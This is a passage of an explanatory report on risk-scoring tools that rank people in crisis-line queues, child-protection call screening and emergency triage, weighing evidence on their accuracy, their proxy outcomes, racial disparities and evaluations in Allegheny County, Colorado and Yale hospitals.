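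Four reviewers then reread the 65 test conversations that the neural network and the counsellor had rated differently. Of the 32 that only the counsellor had rated as higher risk, the reviewers agreed with the model on 15. Of the 33 that only the model had flagged, they agreed with it on either 13 or 20, because the paper's table and text give different figures. If the reviewers were right, the model's sensitivity in that test rises from about 64% to about 80%. But nobody reread the conversations that the model and the counsellor had rated the same, and both had probably missed some people in danger, so 80% is likely to be too high.

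Swaminathan and colleagues' system reached 98% sensitivity on ordinary patient messages, most of them nothing like a crisis. An earlier test was much harder because many of its messages came from the week before a patient's known crisis. In that test, the system also flagged 88% of the non-crisis messages. Only 35% of the flagged messages were crises, compared with 33% of all messages in the test, so a flag gave staff almost no information. Most people who write to a crisis line are already distressed, so the harder test is probably the better guide to how such a system would perform there.

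| Model | What it read | Urgent cases | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | Opening messages | Not given | 86% | Not given |
| Xu and colleagues | Counselling data | About 11% | 87% | 65% |
| Broadbent and colleagues | Whole conversations | 15% | 62% | 60% |
| Swaminathan and colleagues | Single messages | 0.5% | 98% | 66% |

"Urgent" means something different in each row, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Broadbent and colleagues' model also had the advantage of reading the whole conversation, including the counsellor's questions and the answers, whereas a queue has to be ordered before that conversation takes place.

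The 98% covers only messages that contained a word or phrase on the system's list of crisis terms. Messages with phrases that were not on the list, such as "tired of being alive", never reached the model. The paper reports four such misses in one place and 28 in another, which would put the sensitivity of the whole system at 97% or 93%. Staff found these misses only because someone later passed the messages to the crisis team, so a crisis that nobody noticed counts as a correct rejection.

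To choose a cut-off for flagging messages, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis. The group settled on 20. If missing a crisis is 20 times as bad as reading a false alarm, flagging a message with probability p of being a crisis is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The cut-off they used was lower, at 1%. A crisis line would have to choose its own ratio, because a false alarm there makes other people in the queue wait longer as well as taking a minute of a specialist's attention.

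With the telehealth system, specialists dealt with flagged messages a median of 8 to 13 minutes after patients sent them, depending on the day. Replies to chat messages had previously taken more than nine hours on average. Most of the remaining delay arose because the software checked for new messages only every ten minutes. The nine-hour average was for a clinic's general inbox, so a crisis line that already answers in minutes has far less to gain.

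### What "active rescue" records

These models learn from proxy outcomes, almost none of which record whether the person came to harm. One possible proxy is active rescue, the crisis-line term for sending police or paramedics to someone. Active rescue is a decision by the service's staff, though it looks objective because it is an event with a time and a date.

At Crisis Text Line, a counsellor who thinks a texter is at high risk brings in a supervisor, who may call emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and can't agree a plan to stay safe. Suppose two texters have the same pills and the same intention. One agrees to give the pills to her mother. The other refuses, so the supervisor sends emergency services. A model trained to predict these rescues would learn to rate opening messages like the first texter's as low risk, although a counsellor's skill may be the reason she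 survived the night.

Low and colleagues' results suggest that such a model partly learns to recognise the rescue decision itself. The strongest predictors of a rescue were mentions of lethal means, mentions of overdose, and the texter writing more than the counsellor. Talk of police and prison came fourth, contributing more than three times as much to the prediction as talk of active suicidal thoughts and plans. People may mention the police because they fear a visit, or because the counsellor has already raised the possibility. In either case, the words follow from the rescue decision and help little in spotting danger at the start.

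The comparison also leaves out texters who wanted to die and had a plan, means and a timeframe, but then calmed down. They would best show whether the model predicts danger or the decision to send a rescue. Instead, it compares 206 rescues with 2,152 texters who wanted to die but had no plan, means or timeframe. The model's earliest prediction used the first quarter of a conversation, around 28 messages, rather than just the opening messages, and its predictions improved as more came in.

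Counsellors' risk ratings are a broader label, but they have the same weakness. Broadbent and colleagues cite a study that found no assessment of suicide risk in over half of the telephone crisis calls it covered. A counsellor who never asks about suicide will probably record a low risk. SafeUT's counsellors could also see a person's earlier use of the app, which the model could not, so some of the model's apparent errors may be due to facts missing from the text. Retraining a model on such ratings passes the counsellors' habits on to its next version.

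*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction in Youth Crisis* (Thomas, 2025) used 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a German chat line for young people. Three trained raters scored the sessions on the Columbia scale, a standard measure that distinguishes a wish to be dead from thinking about a method, preparing for an attempt or making one. They settled disagreements by discussion. The classifier distinguished well between the three groups (no suicidal thoughts, thoughts only, and steps beyond thoughts), with an average area under the curve of 0.89. This is the chance that it scores a random member of a group above a random non-member, and guessing would give 0.5.

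Using careful raters removes the differences between counsellors, but the raters still know only what the person typed. The study also excluded sessions that were too short to assess or that ended early. Such sessions are common on a real line, and a ranking system has to rank them too.

### When a flag leads to a police visit

Wrongly flagging someone in a queue makes other people wait somewhat longer, but a mistaken rescue can do far more harm. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, a person called Phoenix remembers police officers who beat and handcuffed them without asking any questions, and two others who spoke to them kindly on another occasion. According to *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support of People*, data from December 2022 showed that 21% of people who died in encounters with US police had a mental illness or a substance use disorder.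 In the same paper, social service providers in Chicago mostly said they would call 911 only as a last resort.

One counsellor in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* says that their training covers the dangers of police contact for some racial groups and for people with a history of trauma. The same counsellor has to encourage callers to go over emergency steps such as ringing 911, and finds this hard to reconcile with the training.

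The cut-off for moving someone up a queue should be much lower than the cut-off for sending police. A false alarm rate of four in every ten flags is tolerable when a flag only means that a counsellor asks a question a few minutes sooner, but it is indefensible when a flag sends an officer to the door. Low and colleagues say that a service should weigh the benefits and harms of emergency visits, which may differ between populations, before using this kind of model. It would be safer still to use the score only to order the queue and not show it to the counsellor, because seeing it can make a rescue seem expected. People who learn that certain words bring the police may also stop using them, which would give the model less information.

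### People who say little at first

Many people open with "hi" or "is anyone there". According to *Network-based prediction of the disclosure of ideation about self-harm and suicide*, online services assess risk mainly through helpers' prompting and people's own explicit disclosure. Yip similarly notes that Open Up's users may not be explicit. A system that reads only opening messages favours people who disclose quickly, and those who need a few minutes to build trust with a helper wait longer to reach one.

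A bare greeting is weak evidence of whether a texter is urgent. If one texter in ten is urgent, someone who has only said hello has roughly a one in ten chance of being urgent, well above that of someone who has asked for help with an exam. A system with a single flag puts both in the same slow line. Queueing researchers recommend a middle group for uncertain cases, which would suit texters who have only said hello.

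Asking people whether they are about to attempt suicide is better than having a model infer it from their messages. Quebec's Suicide.ca asks about an imminent attempt on its intake form, and a text line could automatically send the same question to anyone whose first messages give the model little information. Some people will not answer a machine honestly, and some will learn which answer gets a faster reply. The question would still give a person in danger who writes little a way to the front of the queue that the ranking alone does not.

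### How the 988 line routes people

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline handles far more people than these services. It received 23.3 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and March 2026, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Vibrant Emotional Health (2026), the non-profit that runs the network for the US government, announced that it would continue to do so under a new five-year agreement from 15 May.

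As of March 2026, the network still routed people by chosen service and location, and GAO describes no step that ranks them by risk based on their words or voice. Texts and chats generally go to a shared portal, where any available counsellor in the person's state can take them. Two states run their own systems for routing calls, and six do so for texts and chats. The centres are independent, so some may set the order of their own queues.

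When a local centre is slow to answer, the network moves the person to a national backup centre rather than reordering the queue. This shortens waits by making more counsellors available, but backup counsellors know less about the clinics and mobile crisis teams near the caller. In September 2025 local centres answered about 83% of all calls but only 43% of texts.

Ranking would do little for the average 988 call, because callers wait little more than half a minute and have not yet said anything to rank them by. It could do more for texts, whose average wait exceeded 12 minutes in the worst month, but it would only change the order in which people get help, without adding staff. About three in four call centres reported being short of staff in a 2025 survey that KFF cites, and contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year before.

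### People who leave before anyone answers

About 460,000 calls reached 988 centres in September 2025. Counsellors answered roughly 90% of them, leaving about 46,000 unanswered. State answer rates for calls ranged from 57% to 100% that month. In the worst months since 2022, the answer rate fell to 82% for texts and 70% for chats. The totals don't show how many of the people who didn't reach a counsellor were in danger.

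The usual measure of waiting makes delays look shorter because it leaves out people who give up. The 988 network defines average time to answer as the time it took for contacts to be answered, so a person who leaves after ten minutes is not counted. Ranking the queue makes this worse, because the people placed last wait longest and have the most time to give up. Those who leave never get a risk rating from a counsellor, so if the model misjudged them, its training data will not include the mistake. A line that ranks people should publish how many leave at each level of risk, and have a counsellor read the messages of those who left.

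Going silent can be a sign of danger. SafeUT clients stopped replying in 25 of the 65 conversations reviewers reread, and in the examples Broadbent and colleagues plotted, the model's estimate of risk stayed high or rose when a distressed client went silent. A text line can often still message someone who has stopped replying. If someone sends an alarming first message and then goes quiet, a counsellor should write to them first, but a queue that treats silence as abandonment would remove them.

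## Child-protection call screening

Most calls to a child-protection hotline are about somebody else's family. A teacher, police officer, doctor or neighbour thinks a child is in danger, and the agency has to decide quickly whether to send an investigator to the home. Someone who texts a crisis line benefits from a higher place in the queue because they want an answer and get it sooner, but a family at the top of a child-protection agency's list may badly want to be lower down.

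Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh, was the first place to use an automated predictive model in screening child-protection calls. It has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Researchers have studied the tool heavily, and the main estimates of its effect come from comparing decisions before and after its introduction. The randomised evidence comes from Colorado, where counties use similar software.

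### From a phone call to a score

Suppose a school counsellor reports that a seven-year-old often arrives hungry and that her mother seemed drunk at the school gate. The report goes through the steps that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*:

1. State staff classify the report. The law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so the score matters only for the rest, which are mostly allegations of neglect and make up about 85% of reports.
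2. A call screener takes the details, checks the names against the county's linked public records and adds anyone else in the household.
3. The screener runs the tool. It combines hundreds of facts about each person, such as earlier child-protection reports, court and jail records, and information from the child's birth record. Race is not among them.
4. For each child, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. The tool converts this into a score from 1 to 20, each covering about a twentieth of the children in the data that the developers used.
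5. The screener sees one result for the whole household, taken from the highest-scoring child.
6. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

The screen at step 5 depends on the score and the children's ages. If the top score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, a "high-risk protocol" notice replaces the number, and the software sets the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor overrides it. If every score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" notice recommends no investigation. Otherwise the screener sees the number without a recommendation. If the hungry seven-year-old scored 9 and her baby brother 18, the screener would see the high-risk notice, although the counsellor had never mentioned the baby.

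The investigator never sees the score, so it can't directly affect what happens after the first visit.

Part of Allegheny County's case for the tool is that screeners without it could look up the same records but had no standard way to weigh them. The county cites an analysis in which screeners had declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If "risk" there means the model's own estimate, as seems likely, those figures measure how often screeners disagreed with the model, and some of the disagreements may have been good decisions.

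### What the model predicts

The county's public page describes the score as the likelihood of harm, but the developers trained the model on removals. Like active rescue on a crisis line, removal is a proxy outcome that records what officials decided. A low score therefore counts as correct when nobody discovers a child's abuse, and a high score counts as correct even when a court removes a child partly because the family is poor. Past surveillance of a family can also raise its later scores. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the developers dropped that outcome because a second call need not mean serious abuse.

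The score does carry information about harm. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) checked a similar Colorado model against hospital records that the model's developers had never seen. Among children whose scores were hidden from social workers, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

However, a high score is easy to misread. In the Colorado model, a score of 1 corresponds to less than a 0.5% chance of removal from home within two years, a score of 15 to 14%, and a score of 20 to 48%. Even a child with the highest score is slightly more likely to stay at home than to be removed. The interface displayed these percentages, but the social workers seem to have discussed only the score out of 20.

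### Coming first as a burden

An investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may gather medical records. In Pennsylvania this can take up to 60 days. Some children are safer afterwards and some families get help they needed, but other families only go through weeks of fear. In Allegheny County, about 9% of the neglect reports that staff investigated led to a child's removal within three months. In the Colorado county, families the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

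This changes whom a false alarm harms. Wrongly putting a caller at the top of an ambulance list makes other people wait longer but does the caller no harm, whereas wrongly putting a family at the top of an investigator's list harms the family itself. A malicious caller can cause that harm on purpose. Several rules that suit other queues also make no sense here. A cap on waiting times, for example, would mean that a family was due an investigation because it had gone a long time without one.

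Deciding whom to investigate therefore requires a judgement about how to weigh a child's safety against the intrusion on families, which data about past cases cannot settle. The arithmetic is the same as for the telehealth company's cut-off. If investigating a child in danger does 20 times as much good as a needless investigation does harm, a visit is worthwhile above about a 5% chance of danger. If it does only five times as much good, the chance has to be above about 17%. In Colorado, a child with a score of 15 has a 14% chance of removal. If removal were a good measure of danger, that child would get a visit under the first ratio but not the second.

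A high risk does not mean that a visit will help. About 30% of the Colorado children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another may have added little.

### The county's 2019 evaluation

The county commissioned Stanford University researchers to evaluate the first version of the tool, and its Department of Human Services published their findings in *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The researchers compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018, adjusting for existing trends and for differences between the families. The county had decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons.

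The share of children investigated largely stopped falling after the tool was introduced, but the tool did not overwhelm investigators with work. More of the investigated children needed further help, meaning that the investigator opened a case or someone reported the child again within two months. This improvement faded somewhat over time, particularly for Black children.

After the county introduced the tool, screeners got no better at deciding which children did not need an investigation. The children they screened out were as likely as before to be the subject of another report, and those aged four to six were slightly more likely. The county attributes this increase to a rule change. Staff used to make a brief home visit whenever a report involved a child under seven, but the county lowered the age limit to four when it introduced the tool. It also gave screeners a bigger part in the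 decision to investigate, which supervisors had previously made. These changes make it hard to tell whether the software caused any difference between the two periods.

The county also wanted screeners to become more consistent with one another, but the evaluators found no evidence that they had. Only 11 screeners had handled enough reports in both periods to compare. Seven investigated more often afterwards and four less often. With so few screeners, the evaluators could have detected only a very large change.

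One likely reason is that staff often did not follow the score. The county called its top band "mandatory" at that time, yet staff investigated only 61% of the children in it.

| Result from the tool | Children investigated, December 2016 to November 2018 |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |

### Why screeners override the score

A 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises what Carnegie Mellon University researchers learned by watching and interviewing the screeners. The screeners didn't know which records the tool used or how much each counted. Some reran it with slightly different details to see how the score moved, and one asked an interviewer to explain it. They decided whether to trust the score based on what the details of the allegation suggested was happening in the family. Some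 also felt pressure to agree with the score, or didn't want the extra work of disagreeing. The county plans better training and feedback on individual overrides.

During the tool's first year, a fault made it display some wrong scores. The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the wrong ones they were shown, so they must have learned something about risk from reading the reports themselves. This was a mild test of their judgement, though. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports and that the displayed score was usually close to the correct one.

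A family's chance of being investigated also depends partly on which worker takes the call. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to recommend an investigation, even for reports with the same score and similar details.

### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

About half of the county's reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. Carnegie Mellon researchers calculated that if staff had always followed the score, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 11 percentage points larger than it was.

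This finding and the county's claim that the tool reduced racial disparities can both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. The Carnegie Mellon researchers compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, whereas the county compares them with staff before the tool existed. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the score-only comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide without people. The comparison is still a useful warning to any agency that might be tempted to save money by letting the tool decide alone.

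Their own study covers 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019 and compares the gap between Black and white families before and after the tool arrived. For removals, they also used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts any change in a group the tool could not have affected. They used abuse reports as that group because the county investigates all of them, whatever the score.

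| Gap between reports involving Black and white children | Before the tool | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Share investigated, similar reports with equal scores | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Share investigated, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Share with a child removed within three months | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

The removal result is the least certain, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1. The gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the tool's first year and then widened again. It stayed narrower only among calls with the highest scores, which suggests that the default to investigate caused most of the narrowing.

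An investigation is a burden as well as a protection, so it matters whether the county closed the gap by investigating fewer Black families or more white ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues think it mainly added white families at high risk. Their evidence is the share of reports that staff chose not to investigate and that ended with a child in foster care within six months. That share fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. In absolute terms, however, both falls were about three reports in every thousand, so the evidence is thin.

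Investigations that found no confirmed maltreatment fell by 18% for both groups. Investigations that led to no foster care within six months fell by 4% overall but rose among families with the highest scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these high-scoring families may have benefited from services at home. If they didn't, the default imposed needless investigations on them. The county's records of investigations and removals can't show whether they benefited.

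Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county and disclose interests in a data-analytics consulting company. The Stanford evaluators, who didn't build it, also found a narrower racial gap, measured by how often investigators opened a case. Estimates have shrunk as the research progressed. The county's 2024 review cites a draft in which the gap in investigations for the highest-risk reports fell by 83%, but the published figure is 65%.

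### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills avoided the problem of simultaneous rule changes by randomising access to the score. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in Larimer County, Colorado, and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports, and they investigated about 30% of them. The software randomly showed or withheld each household's scores, and families reported again stayed in the same group.

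The Colorado tool differs from Allegheny's in two ways that affect how staff can use it. It gives a score but no default decision. It also does not use the current allegation, so the team has information that the model lacks. The team heard the allegation read out in full, looked at the score and then talked until everyone agreed. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

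To measure harm, Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit from 30 days after the first report.

| Visits per child | Score withheld | Change when shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
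| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six improved, though none of the changes is statistically significant at the 0.05 level on its own. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference in the index between children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial and the rest. The fall in injuries is 29% in the paper's abstract but 21% in its whole-sample results and conclusion. The larger figure may come from children reported in the first year, whom the researchers could follow for longer.

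With the score, 60% fewer children ended up in the worst 1% of the index, which is about 20 children. Grimon and Mills hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so the result deserves more caution than its low p-value suggests. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals.

The effect on Black children is even less certain, because the study included only 170 of them. When teams couldn't see scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, but when they could, the rates were about the same. Some groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children. Across all scores, investigations of Black children fell by 13 percentage points when teams could see scores, which could be chance. Grimon and Mills detected no rise in harm among low-scoring Black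 children, but the group was so small that they could easily have missed one.

They also report that earlier versions of their work overstated the statistical evidence that the tool narrowed the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. The error came from how a software command handled their variables. The corrected estimates still show the gaps shrinking by 50% to 80%, but this could be due to chance.

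### What happened when teams departed from the score

The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, whether or not they could see the scores. Seeing the scores did not change the total number of investigations, but it changed which children the teams chose. When a team had seen the score, the children it did not investigate suffered less harm afterwards. Investigators also found an existing injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not.

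Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Teams mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a concern was new or old more often when they had the score. The researchers think the score spared teams from piecing together a long family history, which left more attention for the allegation itself. Almost all of the benefit came in the half of reports where the notes showed uncertainty, through words such as "unclear" or a question mark. The trial can't rule out that the score also worked partly as a reminder to consider the family's past.

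They then estimated what following the score alone would have done:

1. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%, the same share as the teams did.
2. Where the teams had made the same choice, they used what actually happened to the child.
3. Where a team had investigated a child whom the score would have passed over, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without a visit, which favours the score.
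4. Where the score would have sent an investigator and the team had not, they tried a range of possible benefits from the visit.

Even with that generous assumption, the score alone did no better than the teams who used it as advice. Following the score alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did, with no sign that this would have made those groups safer. In the Swedish ambulance trial, by contrast, dispatchers would have picked the sickest patient more often by always following the score. The Swedish model used notes from the current call, while the Colorado model used only data from before the call.

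A narrower rule, closer to Allegheny's default, would require an investigation for every child with a score of 20. Among children with that score whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team hadn't seen the score, but only 0.1 above when it had. The rule would therefore have caught children whom teams missed without the score, but added little once teams could see it. In Allegheny, by contrast, the default seems to have produced most of the narrowing in racial gaps. The two counties differ in too many ways to say why, but a group of six who must agree may need a default less than a screener and a supervisor handling part of a daily load of more than 80 decisions.

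### Design choices that raise a family's score

Even if the tool improves decisions on average, it may include factors that it shouldn't. *The Devil is in the Details* reports an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which obtained the county's data and the weights of the version in use in 2021. The ACLU's main concern is that the developers treated policy decisions as technical ones.

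The choice to judge a household by its highest-scoring child makes larger families more likely to get the high-risk notice. Suppose each child has a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more. A one-child family then has a 15% chance of the notice, and a family with four children has a 48% chance if the scores are independent. Siblings' scores are similar, so the real difference is smaller. Under the household rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, against 20% of others. Family size alone does not explain this gap, because Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

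The auditors also object to variables that record whether someone has ever been in a public system. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail is flagged permanently, whatever the charge and even without a conviction. The jail variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. Records of mental-health treatment come from public agencies, so a parent who pays for a private therapist does not appear in them. The auditors found that, among people whose data were otherwise identical, those with a behavioural-health record for the alleged perpetrator scored up to three points higher.

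These variables added very little accuracy. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation records, its area under the curve fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Dropping the "ever" variables had the same effect on accuracy and narrowed the racial gap only slightly. Among reports listing five or more people, the gap in high-risk labels fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

The ACLU asked the county for comment twice before publication and received none. Some of the county's earlier statements address parts of the audit. Its policy of assessing every child on a report, not only the alleged victim, is older than the tool. On privacy, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) argued that the tool uses nothing that screeners could not already look up. That is true but incomplete, because screeners seldom had time to read everything and the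 tool counts every record every time. Two outside ethicists commissioned by the county judged the tool appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives.

The alternatives to predictive models have serious flaws. About two thirds of US states use some version of a checklist called Structured Decision Making, which staff fill in by hand. The county's review describes a California test that compared the 7% of children whom a predictive model ranked highest with an equally large group whom the checklist rated as very high risk. About 75% of the model's group went into foster care, compared with 50% of the checklist's. The model had an advantage on this measure because such models learn to predict something close to foster care, but confirmed allegations of abuse were also more common in its group (33% against 13%).

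Rittenhouse and colleagues found smaller racial gaps among screeners who used the tool than among those who didn't, which counters the charge that it made the gaps worse. This finding doesn't settle the objection to particular variables. If the county can drop probation records and lose 0.002 in accuracy, it should be able to give families a reason for keeping them.

### Press scrutiny and withdrawals

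In April 2022 the Associated Press questioned the reliability of tools like Allegheny's and warned that they could harden racial disparities, in an investigation that WHYY ran as *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. The county replied ten days later that several points were inaccurate. The Carnegie Mellon researchers then published a response to what they considered errors in the article's account of their work.

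According to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), the Associated Press later reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the Allegheny tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. The ACLU's matched cases show how that could happen, since a record of mental-health treatment alone could raise a score. The studies of racial gaps don't test for this, and a tool could narrow the gap between Black and white families while treating disabled parents worse.

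Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using its screening algorithm in 2022 after concerns that it might disproportionately affect Black families. California's Department of Social Services abandoned plans for a predictive tool, partly for the same reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that worries about equity shouldn't automatically rule a tool out, because the Allegheny results suggest that the right tool in the right setting can narrow racial gaps while improving decisions. They also warn that these results may not carry over to other agencies, particularly where the software gives a score without a default decision. Without its own comparison, Oregon could not know whether its algorithm was widening or narrowing the racial gap.

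## Emergency department triage

A hospital can often tell within a day whether it triaged a patient correctly, because it records who needed a ventilator, an operation or a bed, whereas crisis lines and child-protection agencies may never find out. The emergency department is therefore the best place to measure how well nurses and software judge urgency. But most tests of software have compared it with the opinion of whoever did the triage, not with what the patient turned out to need.

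### How often triage nurses get it wrong

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Their study is the source of the figure that about a third of high-acuity patients get the wrong level on the index. Five emergency physicians and three nurses listed the treatments that mark a patient as seriously ill, such as a ventilator or certain emergency drugs, and an algorithm searched every record for them. Nurses had put 65.9% of the patients who got such a treatment at level 1 or 2. The rest, including people with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs (level 4) and people in septic shock (level 3), had a level meant for stable patients.

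Nurses also assigned the wrong triage level in 32.2% of all visits, but nine in ten of those errors were overtriage. Undertriage affected 3.3% of visits, and about a third of those cases met the researchers' stricter definition of a meaningful error.

The published rates imply that about 3% of patients, and about one in nine of those at level 1 or 2, needed one of the listed treatments. A triage nurse, like a dispatcher listening for cardiac arrests, is looking for a rare event. The other eight in nine patients at level 1 or 2 weren't all triaged wrongly, because level 2 also includes people in severe pain and people at high risk who turn out to be fine.

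The method uses later events to assess nurses' decisions, so a patient who was stable at the desk and collapsed two hours later counts as a miss. But some misses look avoidable. Among undertriaged level 3 patients who needed an emergency drug, about half needed concentrated dextrose for low blood sugar, and more than half of those were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug, which their pharmacy records already showed. Undertriage was also three times as common at some hospitals as at others.

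### From vital signs to a suggested level

Software can take a patient's medical history into account at once, which a nurse with a few minutes per patient often can't. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how one commercial tool does this:

1. The nurse records the patient's age, sex, means of arrival and main complaint, along with pulse, breathing rate, oxygen level, temperature and blood pressure. The software also uses the patient's current medical problems.
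2. Models fitted to that particular hospital estimate three probabilities. One is for critical care, meaning intensive care or death in hospital. The others are for emergency surgery and for admission to any ward.
3. If the chance of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise the chance of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5.
4. The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short explanation in plain language. The software writes it from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts that produced it.
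5. The nurse accepts the level or chooses another.

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes in feeling weak, with a fast pulse and slightly low blood pressure. The model puts his chance of needing critical care at 6%. If the hospital's threshold is 5%, the software suggests level 2 and names his pulse and blood pressure as the main reasons. With a normal pulse his chance might have been 2%, and a 40% chance of admission would have put him at level 3. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

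The software's lower levels differ slightly in meaning from those in the ESI, where a nurse counts the kinds of resource a stable patient will need. A healthy 25-year-old who needs a blood test and an X-ray is level 3 in the ESI, but the software would probably suggest level 4 because almost no patients like that are admitted.

### What changed at three hospitals

In a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*, Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before each of three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system adopted this tool with the 180 days after. The figures below come from Levin and colleagues, who later reused the data.

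| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Patients at levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Left before staff decided on their care | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 barely changed, from 22,769 to 22,721. These totals don't show whether the patients assigned to those levels were sicker than before. The large change was at the less urgent end of the scale, where nurses moved many patients from the crowded middle level to fast-track areas that treat minor problems quickly. Fast-tracking shortens the average stay for the same reason that taking short contacts first shortens the average wait on a crisis line. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

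This quality-improvement study had no control group. The first department switched the tool on in May 2021, so its "before" period was the pandemic winter that began in late November 2020, when patients and staffing were unusual. Statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this. However, stays shortened while visits rose by almost a tenth, and busier departments normally keep patients longer.

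Levin and colleagues attribute the extra visits, which brought in $15.4 million more revenue, to the freed capacity, though visits recovering after the pandemic could explain some of the increase. They estimate that the hospitals' margin rose by $12.6 million if most of a department's costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Under the first assumption, a hospital could justify paying up to $66 per visit for a tool that makes a department 5% more efficient, compared with less than $5 under the second. Either way, a hospital can have a good financial reason to buy triage software whether or not its sickest patients do any better.

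Several of the researchers have a stake in the product. Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Radiometer, a Danaher Corporation subsidiary, sells it. Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who worked on both papers, are entitled to royalties and work for another Danaher subsidiary. Taylor reports research funding from a third subsidiary. Danaher paid for the economic analysis.

A study that did randomise patients is harder to believe. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* split 18,000 adults at one hospital equally between Infermedica's AI-supported triage, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester scale. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI than with the Manchester scale (95% confidence interval 53% to 68%). With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow implies that roughly 6% of the Manchester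 patients died before leaving the department, compared with well under 1% in an ordinary emergency department. The researchers say they could not firmly establish cause and effect.

### Language models reading real triage records

The Yale tool learned from years of a hospital's own data. A general-purpose language model can read a triage note with no special training, so researchers have given such models thousands of past records and compared their levels with those that staff assigned. Most use a measure called quadratic-weighted kappa:

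κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two levels ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa squares the gap between triage ratings, so a gap of one level counts as 1, two levels as 4 and three levels as 9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but undertriage and overtriage of the same size count equally.

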